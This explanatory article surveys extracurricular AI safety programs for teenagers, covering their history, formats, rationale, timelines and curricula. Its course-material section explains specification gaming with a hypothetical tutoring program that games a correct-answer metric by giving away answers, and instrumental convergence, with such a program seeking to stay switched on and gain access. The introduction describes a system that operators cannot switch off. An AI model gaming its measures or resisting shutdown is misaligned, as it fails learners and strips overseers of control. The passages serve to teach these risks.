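# Extracurricular programs that introduce high school students to AI safety

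## What these programs are and how they developed

Extracurricular AI safety programs introduce high school students to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and to the work of reducing them. The programs are camps, online courses, research fellowships and contests. The oldest, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), began in the United States in 2012 as a summer camp for students gifted in mathematics. Most of the programs are small, select students for academic talent and charge families little or nothing.

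AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. AI alignment is the part of that work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A course might introduce the problem with a system that engineers train to score well on some measure of its work, but that finds a way to raise the score without doing the work. This fault is harmless in a video game, but it could do great damage in a system that runs a company's computers and that its operators can no longer easily check or switch off. The most extreme danger is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

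Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Many of them hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Far more people could live in the centuries ahead than live now, so longtermists give great weight to preventing extinction. People can work on AI safety without accepting either idea, but EA has funded or staffed many of the programs described here, and several teach its ideas alongside material on AI.

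### Risk-focused programs and general AI camps

A program is risk-focused if its organizers set out to introduce teenagers to large-scale risks, including AI. A general AI camp mainly teaches students to build or use AI, with safety or ethics as one component.

Both universities and companies run general camps. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Scholars* houses 16- and 17-year-olds on campus for four weeks and requires no coding experience. At the University of Maryland's *TRAILS AI Camp*, a three-week day program, students examine the ethical dilemmas of AI through team projects, field trips and guest talks, so the camp spends more time on ethics than the label "general" might suggest. Inspirit AI, a company, advertises a $1,400 course for grades 9 to 12 in its *AI Scholars Program Overview*.

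Risk-focused programs may spend less time on AI than other AI programs do. A student at Carnegie Mellon spends a month on AI, while a student at SPARC may spend more time on statistics than on AI safety. Several of the risk-focused programs are also rationality camps, which are residential programs on reasoning and decision-making that spend only part of their time on AI.

### Four formats

At a residential camp, a student applies in the winter, hears back in the spring, lives for about ten days with some thirty others in a round of classes, projects and informal conversation, and afterwards joins an alumni network. An online course asks for less. For Leaf, the largest provider in this group, a student fills in a half-hour form, takes a puzzle and personality assessment, and then spends about five hours a week for five weeks on readings, live seminars and projects. (The application steps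 come from *Leaf Summer 2026*, a listing on an effective altruism website whose text an AI system generated.)

In a research fellowship, students train in research for a few weeks, then compete for a place in the next stage, where they spend about two months on their own project with a mentor. In a contest, students submit finished work or work through a set of problems, and judges rank the entries for prizes.

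Contests focused on large-scale risks have mostly been part of fellowships. When Peter McIntyre launched the fellowship of Non-Trivial, an online research program for teenagers, he offered a $500 scholarship to every participant and up to $30,000 for the best projects, according to his *Non-Trivial Fellowship*. Independent competitions such as the International Olympiad of AI, where some alumni of Leaf and Non-Trivial have won medals, belong with the general programs.

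### SPARC and the European camps

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang founded SPARC. *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) describes them as AI researchers and safety advocates. They were early in their careers, and four years later Christiano and Steinhardt were still graduate students and Zhang was a visiting assistant professor of mathematics. Critch worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organizations devoted to AI safety. Salamon directed the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques to adults and was SPARC's legal and financial home. Only Salamon was paid for her work on the camp.

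These details come from *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, the write-up of a 2016 grant by Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy wrote that SPARC had existed for three years, which would put the first camp in 2013. But Davey gives 2012, and SPARC itself reports a camp every year since 2012, so that date is better supported.

People close to SPARC have described its purpose in different ways. Zhang, its director, told Davey that the aim was to produce future leaders in any field, "whether it's AI, academia, medicine, or law", and that the instructors discussed effective altruism without pushing students to join. According to *SPARC applications are now live*, written by a former participant, people around CFAR started the camp to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and EA, and the focus widened later. In the proposal that won SPARC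 a grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, the organizers also promised to emphasize AI and choosing a career of high positive impact, with AI safety research as "a primary consideration".

The accounts are compatible if AI safety was a founding motive but only one of many subjects taught. By Davey's count, the instructors taught more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk over the summers of 2016 and 2017. The camp also taught social skills and improvisation. SPARC still lists "more safety oriented" AI literacy alongside estimation, causal inference and personal agency.

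Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* records funding for EuroSPARC, a 2016 European pilot that CFAR planned as an eight-day camp on the American model. The organizers renamed it the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) and held it in the UK in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 Jan Kulveit became director and operations moved to a new legal entity in Prague. The team received more funding in 2022 and began to run several camps a year, according to PAIR's *FAQs*. In 2023 it grouped the camps under the name FABRIC and added the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), a more technical camp on AI and cognition.

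FABRIC's camps, including ESPR and PAIR, are borderline examples of AI safety programs. Davey reported in 2018 that ESPR was "explicitly focused on AI risk", but ESPR's *FAQ* describes the camp's subject as applied rationality and lists AI as one topic among others, including cryptography, game theory and judgment under uncertainty. PAIR combines AI, mathematics and introspection, and its organizers say little about risk when they advertise it. The reasons for counting the camps as risk-focused are that they descend from SPARC and that Open Philanthropy, their early funder, said in *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality* that it expected ESPR to orient students toward problems the foundation considered high impact.

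FABRIC's *ASPR & WARP* announced two camps for 2024. The Asian Spring Programme on Rationality (ASPR), FABRIC's first camp in Asia, was scheduled for February in Taiwan. The Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP), a joint venture with SPARC that alternates between Europe and the United States, was scheduled for spring in Oxford. FABRIC lists four camps for 2024, its highest yearly total, followed by three for 2025 and two for 2026.

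### Atlas, Leaf, Non-Trivial and the move online

Three new organizations entered the field between 2021 and 2022, two of them with residential programs. In October 2021, a small team in Britain ran a residential pilot called "Building a Better Future". The team wrote to about 200 schools, many of which had never heard of it, received about 70 applications and accepted 16 students, all of whom attended. A new managing director took over in 2022 and developed the project under the name Leaf.

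The Atlas Fellowship was far more lavish. In its launch announcement, Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a colleague offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19 an all-expenses-paid summer program and a $50,000 scholarship each. According to Atlas Fellowship, the scholarship fell to $10,000 in the second year, when the program ran for 11 days and its electives covered topics including the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). The organizers closed the program in November 2023, partly because the funding landscape had changed.

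Non-Trivial was online from the start. McIntyre had spent five years at 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice based on effective altruism. He opened the first fellowship in 2022 to pre-university students aged 14 to 20, initially in the EU and the UK. Applicants needed no background in effective altruism. An online program could reach far more students than a camp with thirty beds, and EA Forum's *Non-Trivial* reports over 25,000 applications in the first year of fellowships.

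Leaf arrived at the online format by trial and error, according to the managing director's review of its first years. It ran a second residential program in 2022 but was disappointed by students' longer-term engagement. In early 2023, it ran two online programs to test whether a cheaper format could provide much of the same value. One was about choosing a university degree and the other about the world's most pressing problems, and together they drew about as many applicants as the residential had. Leaf then put more effort into a larger residential, the Changemakers Fellowship, and surveyed both accepted and narrowly rejected applicants three months later. The survey showed benefits that seemed too small to justify the cost, and the director decided to put residential programs aside indefinitely.

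Courses tied mostly to school subjects replaced them. Demand was weak at first, with 153 applications for a history course in late 2023. In early 2024 Leaf offered courses on mathematics and ethics, on history and on AI, and received 1,563 applications, twice as many as for the Changemakers Fellowship. The director credited a better product, a better website and an alumni video on TikTok that reached 100,000 views. The mathematics course attracted five times as many applications as the AI course, which is one reason Leaf has kept AI as a single course in a wider catalog. STEM Learning's *Dilemmas and dangers in AI* openly advertised the AI course to British schools as including talks by professionals working on existential risks from AI.

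The move online therefore happened among the newer organizations. SPARC and FABRIC still run residential camps, each planned for about thirty students. The online programs now reach far more students. Leaf and Non-Trivial reported in September 2026 that Leaf had awarded 684 certificates that year and that 417 students had completed Non-Trivial's introductory stage. SPARC and FABRIC's three summer camps had room for about 90 students in total. Comparing student numbers overstates the difference in total exposure, however, because a camp student gets ten days of near-constant company and an online student gets perhaps 25 hours of study.

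In late 2025, Leaf and Non-Trivial were still advertising separately run cohorts, and their *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students* described a formal integration as only "one future possibility". By September 2026, Non-Trivial had come under the legal umbrella of Leaf's American nonprofit. The two still have distinct programs, each with its own lead staff, but share one full-time leader, Jonah Boucher. McIntyre remains as an adviser. The organizations say the consolidation prepares them for growth, and they aim to have 1,600 students in their main programs over the next year.

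Funding probably mattered too. Non-Trivial had earlier reported an unexpected funding gap after the foundation Good Ventures withdrew from high school programs. Carina Initiatives is now a multi-year anchor funder of Leaf and Non-Trivial and also funds ESPR, so a single donor supports much of the field.

### The programs of 2026

Four of the five organizations named above were still offering programs to teenagers in 2026, and the table lists the main programs. Leaf and Non-Trivial have reported results from finished cohorts. The camp dates are those that SPARC and FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* announced in advance.

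| Program | Format | Ages | Length in 2026 | Price to families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Residential camp, California | High school, mostly 11th grade and above | 10 days, July 22 to August 1 | Free |
| ESPR | Residential camp, Somerset, UK | 16–19 | 10 days, July 26 to August 5 | Free, with meals and lodging; travel scholarships |
| PAIR | Residential camp, Somerset, UK | 16–21 | 10 days, August 22 to September 1 | Free, with meals and lodging; travel scholarships |
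| Leaf | Online courses | 15–19 | 5 weeks at about 5 hours a week, in winter and summer cohorts | Sliding scale, about $200 for most; free if needed |
| Non-Trivial Research Foundations | Online research training | 14–20 | About 4 weeks, between February and March | Free; donations optional |
| Non-Trivial Fellowship | Online research fellowship with prizes | 14–20 | 8 weeks, between June and August | Free; donations optional |

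Some age limits are not firm. SPARC accepts applications from high school students and from students who have not finished their first year of university, but Borderless' *SPARC*, an entry on a listings site, notes that the program rarely admits anyone below the 11th grade. *Online incubator with mentorship* gives Non-Trivial's upper age limit as 19, while the organization itself has given 20.

Leaf is the only program in the table that charges families tuition, and it started doing so recently; its AI course was free to British students in 2024. Parents of the winter 2026 cohort paid $45,000 in total. The cohort earned 320 certificates at a completion rate of 87 percent, which implies that about 370 students enrolled. If some 40 percent of them paid nothing, as Leaf's figures suggest, the others paid roughly $200 each, which is consistent with the price Leaf quotes. A third cohort is due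 to start on October 12 and run into late November.

No program in the table began in 2025 or 2026. The newest camp, PAIR, began in 2023, and Non-Trivial first reported graduates of its introductory stage, then called the Finalist Program, for 2024. All three camps are in the United States or the United Kingdom. FABRIC's Taiwan camp last took place in February 2025, and ASPR directs 2026 applicants to the two camps in Somerset. Students travel to the Somerset camps from many countries, and the online programs draw from an even wider area. Non-Trivial's 137 fellows in 2026 came from 26 countries. Leaf accepts students from anywhere who speak fluent English and can join live seminars scheduled for British and American time zones.

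## The reasoning for starting before university

The case for reaching teenagers starts from a supposed shortage of capable people in AI safety. Most students choose their subjects and universities before they have heard of the field. If they learned about it sooner, some would choose differently, and a few exceptional ones might do a large share of the field's most important work.

The organizers give similar reasons. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* argues that a lack of talented applicants and entrepreneurs is holding back work on many of the world's most pressing problems. Leaf believes that schools push clever teenagers to get into university but do little to help them think about how to use their abilities. Harris (2023), who was running Leaf at the time, listed "informed academic and career choices" among its aims in *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf*. Non-Trivial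 wants to reach students before they face "option-constraining decisions", such as what to study at university. By late 2023, it was also naming existential risks, such as advanced AI, as the problems it considered most pressing.

Open Philanthropy made the funder's version of the argument in a call for proposals, which sought programs for people aged 15 to 25 who were unusually talented in fields such as science, economics, philosophy or debate. It hoped participants would later suit careers in AI alignment research, biosecurity or national security, and it asked programs to introduce them to people already doing such work. Its examples included summer research programs as well as SPARC and ESPR. Because the age range is wide, a funder could accept everything in the call and still prefer to start with 19-year-olds at university.

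### How well the claims hold up

Some evidence suggests that few people work on AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at under 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1 percent at one of them. But these teams may be small because companies budget little for them, not because they lack candidates. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* observed that organizations in the field can pick the top 1 percent of applicants. An employer with hundreds of applicants may still lack people who can lead a research project, and a program that produces more applicants of the usual kind would then help very little. The shortage is therefore a better argument for finding exceptional people than for finding many people.

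The claim about early choices is strongest in Britain, where students usually narrow their studies to three or four subjects at 16. Leaf lowered its minimum age from 16 to 15 so that students could attend before making that choice. A student who drops mathematics at 16 will find it hard to enter a computer science degree at 18. American students often settle on a main subject only after they reach university, so first hearing about AI safety at 19 limits their options less.

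Strong students already hear much of the advice that is useful at 16, such as to keep up mathematics, aim for a good university and do interesting projects. A program adds more for students who would otherwise have drifted into medicine or finance but who, on reflection, would rather do something else. When Leaf tested an online program about choosing a degree, it found that the program affected participants' choices, although the subject appealed to fewer applicants than Leaf had expected.

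It is harder to say how many teenagers have already encountered the ideas. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (Harris, 2023) reports where 63 British participants in Leaf's programs had first or mainly heard of effective altruism. According to an automatic summary attached to it, 22 percent named Leaf itself, 21 percent friends, 14 percent school and 11 percent Non-Trivial. About a third of these students therefore first or mainly heard of it through a program of this kind. But Harris included only teenagers who had heard of effective altruism and had joined a Leaf program, so the figures don't show what share of all teenagers know of it. They also concern effective altruism and not AI safety, which a student in 2026 can come across in the news.

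The claim that early contact changes later choices has the most discouraging history. Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) taught the ideas of effective altruism in schools. Bullock and Low reported in *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* that in 2018 it ran 106 workshops for 2,580 participants at 40 institutions. The students were keen, but the team had trouble keeping them involved and suspended the work.

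*High school EA outreach* (Low, Bullock, Barnett and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of SHIC and several similar projects. One contributor, Brenton Mayer, estimated that more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join university groups or change their career plans. Another 10 to 20 had cut their meat consumption or started fundraisers. Mayer thought this was a poor result compared with running a university group. In surveys, most students said they liked the ideas and many planned to act on them, but few did anything in the following months.

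Supporters of the newer programs reply that these projects tested the wrong thing, because a workshop lasts only an hour or two and reaches whichever students are in the classroom. The same workshop might have done just as badly with a random group of university students. Low herself thought that outreach could work if organizers attracted very promising students to a longer program, which is roughly what Leaf and Non-Trivial later built. The supporters' reply is reasonable, but it only removes a piece of evidence against selective programs and doesn't show that they work.

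The last claim is that a few very able people produce much of a program's results. If so, a program with a low average success rate could still be worthwhile, because one outstanding researcher might justify several cohorts. But organizers would have to recognize such people at 16, before universities have done any sorting. Academic ability may also be a poor guide to interest. In the comments on *High school EA outreach*, a contributor who had looked over the data, but not analyzed it carefully, saw no clear link between a school's ranking and its students' interest in the workshops, though students from elite schools might be better placed to act on the ideas later.

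### Reaching the same students at university

The main objection to starting early is that somebody would have reached the same students a few years later. The programs choose strong students, who tend to go to universities that have AI safety groups. According to Non-Trivial and Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented*, more than half of the alumni who reported where they were studying had gone to an Ivy League university or one of the global top ten. An organization called Kairos now handles most of the support for university AI safety groups, according to a summary on the page of *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline*. If a 16-year-old would have joined one of those groups at 19 anyway, the program gives them a three-year head start but doesn't add anyone to the field.

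People in effective altruism often say they wish they had found it sooner, and Low and colleagues give this as a reason for trying school outreach. Since everyone who says this did eventually find it, their regret is evidence that earlier contact would have saved them time, but not about how many people never joined who would have done so at 16.

Without earlier programs, the field would probably miss students with fewer ways into it, such as those who attend universities with no AI safety group, live in countries where few people work on these risks, or fill their university years with other commitments before anyone approaches them. Open Philanthropy especially encouraged proposals for people who lacked access to the relevant intellectual communities. An online program can reach such students more easily than a camp can. But if it selects mainly for the credentials that also get students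 into Oxford or Berkeley, it will tend to pick those whom university groups would have found anyway.

Early contact could also make later contact work better. In a comment on Non-Trivial's funding appeal, someone who had met its students through work at 80,000 Hours thought the program had often been their first exposure to effective altruism or their first real chance to apply it. They also credited Non-Trivial with connecting students before university, which they said helped the university groups. If that is common, neither the school program nor the university group can take sole credit for recruiting a student who needed both. The comment is the impression of a supporter who had just donated.

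Another objection is that younger people are less ready for the ideas. In *EA Survey 2020*, a survey of people involved in effective altruism, those who had joined at about 20 reported more engagement than those who had joined younger or older. This does not support the idea that younger is simply better, but it does not prove that contact at 16 works worse. People choose when to join, the community may serve university students better than anyone else, and those who joined young and then left are unlikely to have answered.

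Observers disagree about how critically teenagers assess the material. One contributor to *High school EA outreach* found that students would usually believe whatever the presenter told them. But a former SHIC student leader said that even some eighth graders at the leader's selective school had asked whether eating less meat would just lower its price and leave production unchanged. Students who accept everything make it harder for organizers to measure a program's effect, because a teenager eager to please an impressive adult may report a change of mind that will not last.

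Some of the difficulty high school students have with introductory programs comes from the material and its presentation, which organizers can change, rather than from the students' age. When Non-Trivial launched its first course in 2022, a high school student commented that introductory fellowships for older people had been overwhelming, with too many unfamiliar ideas and long words, and that the new course was easier to digest. Leaf also noticed some signs that students felt overwhelmed at its 2022 residential. Another commenter on Non-Trivial's course said it would have put them off after about the age of 15 because it looked childish.

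### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 students graduate from a program and ten eventually work in AI safety. Six of those ten would have done so without the program, but it leads them to start one year sooner. The other four each work in the field for ten years.

The program then adds 40 years of work from the four new people (4 × 10) and 6 years from the six who arrived early (6 × 1), or 46 years in total. This is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. An organizer who took credit for all ten careers would claim 100 years, more than twice as much.

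If *a* graduates enter the field and *b* of them would have entered anyway, the added work in years is (*a* − *b*) × *L* + *b* × *g*, where *L* is how long each additional person works and *g* is how many years each of the others gains by starting early. In the table, *a* and *L* are both ten, and *b* and *g* vary.

| Case | Would have entered anyway | Years gained by each | Added years of work |
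|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 6 of 10 | 1 | 46 |
| Few would have entered anyway | 2 of 10 | 1 | 82 |
| Most would have entered anyway | 9 of 10 | 1 | 19 |
| All would have entered anyway | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 |
| No time gained | 6 of 10 | 0 | 40 |
| More time gained | 6 of 10 | 3 | 58 |

The result ranges from 10 to 82 depending on how many students would have entered anyway, but only from 40 to 58 depending on the years gained. The total number of entrants affects the result about as much as the number who would have entered anyway, since an eleventh entrant who would otherwise have stayed out adds another ten years. Organizers can count entrants by following their alumni, but they can't observe what the same students would have done without the program. The estimate can therefore go furthest wrong on the number who would have entered anyway.

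The same problem makes it hard to compare programs at different stages. According to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 80 percent of alumni of later-stage AI safety fellowships now work in the field, far more than any high school program could expect. But people who apply to those fellowships have mostly decided on AI safety already. If 75 of every 100 would have found work in the field anyway, which is again an assumption, the fellowship adds five people, only one more than the hypothetical school program.

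Fewer students enter the field when some lose interest along the way. Suppose 30 of the 100 graduates leave the program planning to work in AI safety, and each year a fifth of those remaining give up the plan. After five years about ten are left, which is the number in the example. If a university group inspired 30 students who were only three years from entering the field, about 15 would be left. A school program can narrow this gap by keeping in touch with alumni or referring them to university groups. This is one reason to judge the program together with what its students do next.

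The example also treats all ten people as equally valuable, which is inconsistent with the argument about exceptional people. If one of them will do more than the other nine combined, the program's value depends mostly on whether that person is one of the four it brought into the field or one of the six who would have entered anyway. A brilliant, curious student who reads widely is probably the most likely of the ten to have found the field alone. A program justified mainly by the exceptional people it reaches therefore especially needs to show that it changed what they did.

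### The delay and the forecasts

A 16-year-old who joins a program in late 2026 will typically leave school in 2028 and finish a first degree in 2031 or 2032. Research careers often take longer. A commenter on *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline* noted that professional research usually comes with a research master's degree or a doctorate, or sometimes a job in industry. A doctorate of four to six years would push the date to between 2035 and 2038. Non-Trivial accepts that its participants typically need several years before they can help.

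Delay makes safety work less valuable even without any forecast about AI. Someone who thinks that safety work loses 10 percent of its value with each year's delay would value work that starts four years later at 66 percent of the same work today. To be as valuable, a program for students four years younger would have to recruit about 50 percent more people for the same money. That might be possible, because online courses are cheap. Leaf's early 2024 cohort cost about £250 for each student who completed the most intensive level.

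The problem is much worse if AI advances as quickly as some forecasts predict. Arb Research collected the dates by which leaders of large AI companies expected AI to do all of AI research and development. One gave mid-2027, another March 2028, and a third a range from 2028 to 2035. A fourth expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. These leaders are raising money and competing for staff, so they have reasons to sound confident.

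In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, an independent forecasting group, estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace held until the middle of 2031, the length would grow more than 5,000-fold, and a system that can do an hour's work today could do two or three years' work. The pace could change well before then, but if it doesn't, today's 16-year-olds will graduate from university into a field where AI does most of the research.

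Slower forecasts leave students far more time. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction, expected it in 2047. The survey's definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Systems could transform AI safety research well before they met that standard. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

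If graduates in the worked example start work in 2031 and human safety research stops being useful on the forecast date, the program's value depends on that date. If the date is 2030, the program adds nothing, because even the early arrivals come too late. If it is 2033, each of the four newcomers has two useful years, and the total is 14 years of work. If it is 2050, each has 19, and the total is 82. A sharp cutoff is too simple, since people may still need to make policy and check the work of AI systems after research is automated. But if the fast forecasts are right, someone who can start next year is much more valuable than someone who can start in 2031. A mid-career grantmaker who commented on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years but got serious about it only after seeing a hiring round on LinkedIn. On a fast timeline,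 advertising a job well may therefore help more than running a summer course for teenagers.

The total of 82 overstates how much slow timelines help the programs. If the field has until 2050, it has many more chances to reach the same students, at university or in their first jobs. If nine of the ten entrants would in that case have entered the field anyway, the total falls to 28. A long pipeline is most valuable if the critical years come in the later 2030s or the 2040s, late enough for today's teenagers to be trained and early enough that waiting for someone else to reach them would be a disadvantage.

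### Contributing before graduation

Organizers can respond to the problem of delay by pointing out that students don't have to wait for a degree to contribute. A member of the team that won Non-Trivial's 2023 fellowship wrote, in a comment on its job advertisement, that the program had shown "there's nothing stopping me from contributing right now". The team had produced a policy proposal on information security at leading AI companies, and the student had continued with similar projects. The student had earlier been interested in cybersecurity and finance, and now planned to work on AI safety or something else that was high-impact and fun.

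Non-Trivial and Leaf list alumni who have published research, written AI legislation that became state law, or started university groups. The organizations chose these examples from more than 500 alumni whose later paths they have mapped, so the examples show that early contributions happen but not how often. Some of the alumni were already 18 or older when they took part.

Early work matters most if advanced AI arrives soon, because it may be all that a teenager can contribute in time. In the worked example's case where the total was zero, a student who did one useful year of research before graduating would contribute that year instead of nothing. The field gains from that year only if the work is good enough for somebody to use, and an experienced researcher may have to spend time supervising it. Students who start groups at university may also contribute by recruiting others before they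 can do research themselves. The original question applies to each of those recruits too, because some would have found the field without the group.

Most graduates are unlikely to follow the quick route. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for* wrote that after Non-Trivial, a student should expect to take an introductory course on AI safety, apply to the competitive paid fellowships, then try less competitive unpaid programs, and then apply to the paid ones again. The student would typically spend much of this time at university, where research experience is easier to get.

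## Course materials: what risk-focused programs teach

What a program teaches partly determines how well it can prepare students for further work. Students on Leaf's AI course spend five weeks on the dangers of AI. Non-Trivial teaches students to carry out a research project, on AI or another subject. The residential camps mainly teach reasoning, and a student at ESPR could attend a full day of classes without hearing about AI.

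The organizers also publish different amounts of detail. Leaf has put a full list of lesson titles online, but the list omits the readings' authors and the contents of the problem sheets. ESPR describes an example day, and PAIR summarizes its topics in a few paragraphs. Neither camp's description includes a reading list or a timetable for the whole ten days.

### Leaf's AI course

"Dilemmas and Dangers in AI" is one of four courses that Leaf runs at the same time. The others approach global problems through mathematics, through biology, and through history and policy. Leaf says each course takes at least 25 hours, in which students study online material in their own time, join a weekly discussion call, solve problem sheets, work on projects and attend talks. They also hand in five activities. For summer 2026, Leaf advertised live seminars with student mentors from Oxford, Cambridge or Ivy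 League universities. Participants therefore discuss the material largely with people a few years older and meet professionals mainly through the talks.

Leaf's *Course curriculum* lists 59 lessons with 6.5 hours of video, which would take up about a quarter of the 25 hours. Four introductory lessons precede five blocks that probably correspond to the five weeks. The table shows the blocks as of January 2026, and Leaf may have changed them for later cohorts.

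| Block | Main topics | Guest speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI and neural networks are; what drives progress; what pioneers of AI think; possible benefits and dangers | Connor Axiotes |
| 2 | Specification gaming; instrumental convergence; bias and ethics in current systems; deepfakes; an exercise on problems in training a model | Jack Parker |
| 3 | Whether AI could cause extinction and what experts think; whether people could unplug a dangerous AI; AI-enhanced dystopia | Jai Patel, Michael Aird |
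| 4 | Interpreting the inner workings of AI; other technical research; careers and competitions | Noah Siegel, Yi-Ling Liu |
| 5 | The problem of deploying AI safely; national and international rules; the debate about pausing AI; degrees and next steps | Holly Elmore |

Students reach the question of extinction only in the 27th lesson. By then they have learned what a neural network is (a program with many numbers that training adjusts so that the output fits the examples) and why such systems might behave badly. Most lessons after the third block are about what people can do.

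Several lessons have the same titles as well-known introductions to AI risk, which they probably use. These introductions include Robert Miles's video on instrumental convergence, Scott Alexander's essay on the pause debate, and *Racing through a minefield*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Miles, Alexander and Karnofsky all think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they differ on what to do about it.

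Judging by their titles, nine of the 59 lessons concern careers, degrees or other ways for students to act. Only three concern the harms of current systems, and two introduce technical safety research. Leaf's stated aims include better academic and career choices, and a school course on AI would probably spend less time on these. One lesson covers ways to help without learning to code, so the course doesn't treat technical research as the only option.

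Some students could continue after the five weeks. For the 2024 edition, STEM Learning listed mentorship and grants of up to £1,000 for alumni projects, which students had to apply for or earn. Alumni of earlier fellowships had researched AI risks, started a podcast about effective altruism and its limits, and joined a Leaf group taking a course by BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches AI safety mostly to adults.

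### Specification gaming: an example

Leaf's second block introduces specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well on the measure its designers chose but doesn't do what they wanted. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a university reading group's curriculum, covers it under "the gap between intended and operationalized goals". Operationalizing a goal means turning it into something a computer can score.

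Suppose a company builds a tutoring program to help students learn algebra. The program can't observe learning directly, so the company trains it to maximize the share of questions that students answer correctly. The program chooses the questions and how much help to give. The numbers below are invented.

| What the program does | Correct answers | Skills learned in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions at the student's level | 70% | 10 |
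| Asks questions the student can already answer | 95% | 2 |
| Gives away the answer in a hint | 100% | 0 |

The company wants the program to ask questions at the student's level, but training favors giving away the answers because that earns the highest score. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since training reinforces whatever raises the score. The designers may also miss the problem during testing if an early version can only ask questions at the student's level. That version raises its score mainly by explaining the algebra better, which helps students learn more. The score stops tracking the company's goal only when the program gains more options.

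If the company bans hints, the program's best remaining choice is to ask easy questions. If the company then gives extra points for hard questions, the program might repeat one hard question until the student memorizes the answer. The designers can fix only the faults they notice, and a more capable program may find ones they miss.

Leaf's next lesson is on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would find some of the same intermediate steps useful. If the tutoring program earned a point for every correct answer and could plan far ahead, it would earn more points by staying switched on and gaining access to more students. The same would be true if it taught French. A lesson in Leaf's third block covers the obvious reply that people could unplug it.

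The tutoring example shows that a designer can easily choose a measure that departs from the goal, but not that such a fault could lead to human extinction. For that, a system would also have to pursue its aims outside its training setting, plan over long periods, and defeat people's attempts to stop it. A student could reasonably accept the example and doubt any of those further claims. Leaf at least teaches specification gaming, instrumental convergence, extinction and unplugging in separate lessons, so students can judge them one at a time.

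### Non-Trivial's research projects

Non-Trivial began by teaching ideas and now mostly teaches research. Its first web course, *How to (actually) change the world* (2022), covered what Non-Trivial described as foundational ideas in effective altruism, such as how much good a person could do by donating, why career choice matters, and expected value reasoning, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability.

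Students now start with four weeks of Research Foundations. According to Borderless' *Research Foundations Program*, they explore their own values, research and rank global problems, and plan a career. They fill in weekly worksheets and talk to one another on Discord. Ranking problems before choosing one is a standard exercise in effective altruism, so students practice one of the movement's main methods even if they choose an unusual topic.

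Students admitted to the eight-week fellowship work alone or in a team, with a facilitator as a mentor. Borderless' *Research Fellows Program* lists the steps: find a project, study the problem in depth, refine an idea, produce a proof of concept, improve it repeatedly and present the result at a Demo Day. Because the proof of concept is a rough version that shows whether the idea could work, students can discover a poor idea before they spend the whole summer on it.

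Non-Trivial has also offered a longer program. In Borderless' *Research Scholars Program*, participants spend at least ten hours a week for 12 weeks on original research with an experienced researcher, and train in methods, data analysis and academic writing. This adds up to at least 120 hours, nearly five times the minimum for a Leaf certificate. Non-Trivial planned for only 12 scholars in 2025, even if it raised enough money for 800 Research Foundations trainees and 150 fellows.

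The winning team in the 2023 summer fellowship worked on information security, studying how leading AI companies could better protect their most advanced models against a breach, theft or destruction. Theft matters for safety because a thief who copies a model can run it without the company's safeguards. The team wrote a policy proposal, compiled a supporting list of promising security practices and recorded a presentation. It won $17,000, taking first prize in both the main category and a separate challenge on AI governance.

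A topic like this suits teenagers because they can study it without an advanced model or much computing power. They also learn to turn a general worry about AI into recommendations that a company could follow. The prize shows that the judges thought well of the proposal, though a company would still have to decide whether the practices were worth adopting.

Other projects may be more technical. EA Forum's page on Non-Trivial lists a 2023 post by Panagiotis Liampas, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, although Liampas may not have written it as a fellow. Inverse reward design is a possible remedy for specification gaming. A system that uses it treats its score as evidence of what the designers wanted rather than as the goal itself. The tutoring program might infer that its designers chose the score with ordinary questions in mind, so a perfect score earned through hints might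 mean little. A risk-averse version would avoid the hints while it was uncertain. A student would need more mathematics for this project than for the tutoring example.

Fellows choose their own problem, but Non-Trivial and its partners influence the choice. For the August 2026 Demo Days, Non-Trivial sought outside experts to help score projects and select the winners of several $10,000 scholarships and eight topic awards. Four of the topic awards' eight sponsors work mainly on AI: METR, MATS, BlueDot and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Two others work on animals, one works on biosecurity, and the last is 80,000 Hours. A student interested in school funding or local history could still enter, but would have a harder time finding a matching award. One of Non-Trivial's priorities for 2025 was to help students choose a problem they were passionate about, perhaps because some had been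 choosing topics for other reasons.

### How the camps teach reasoning

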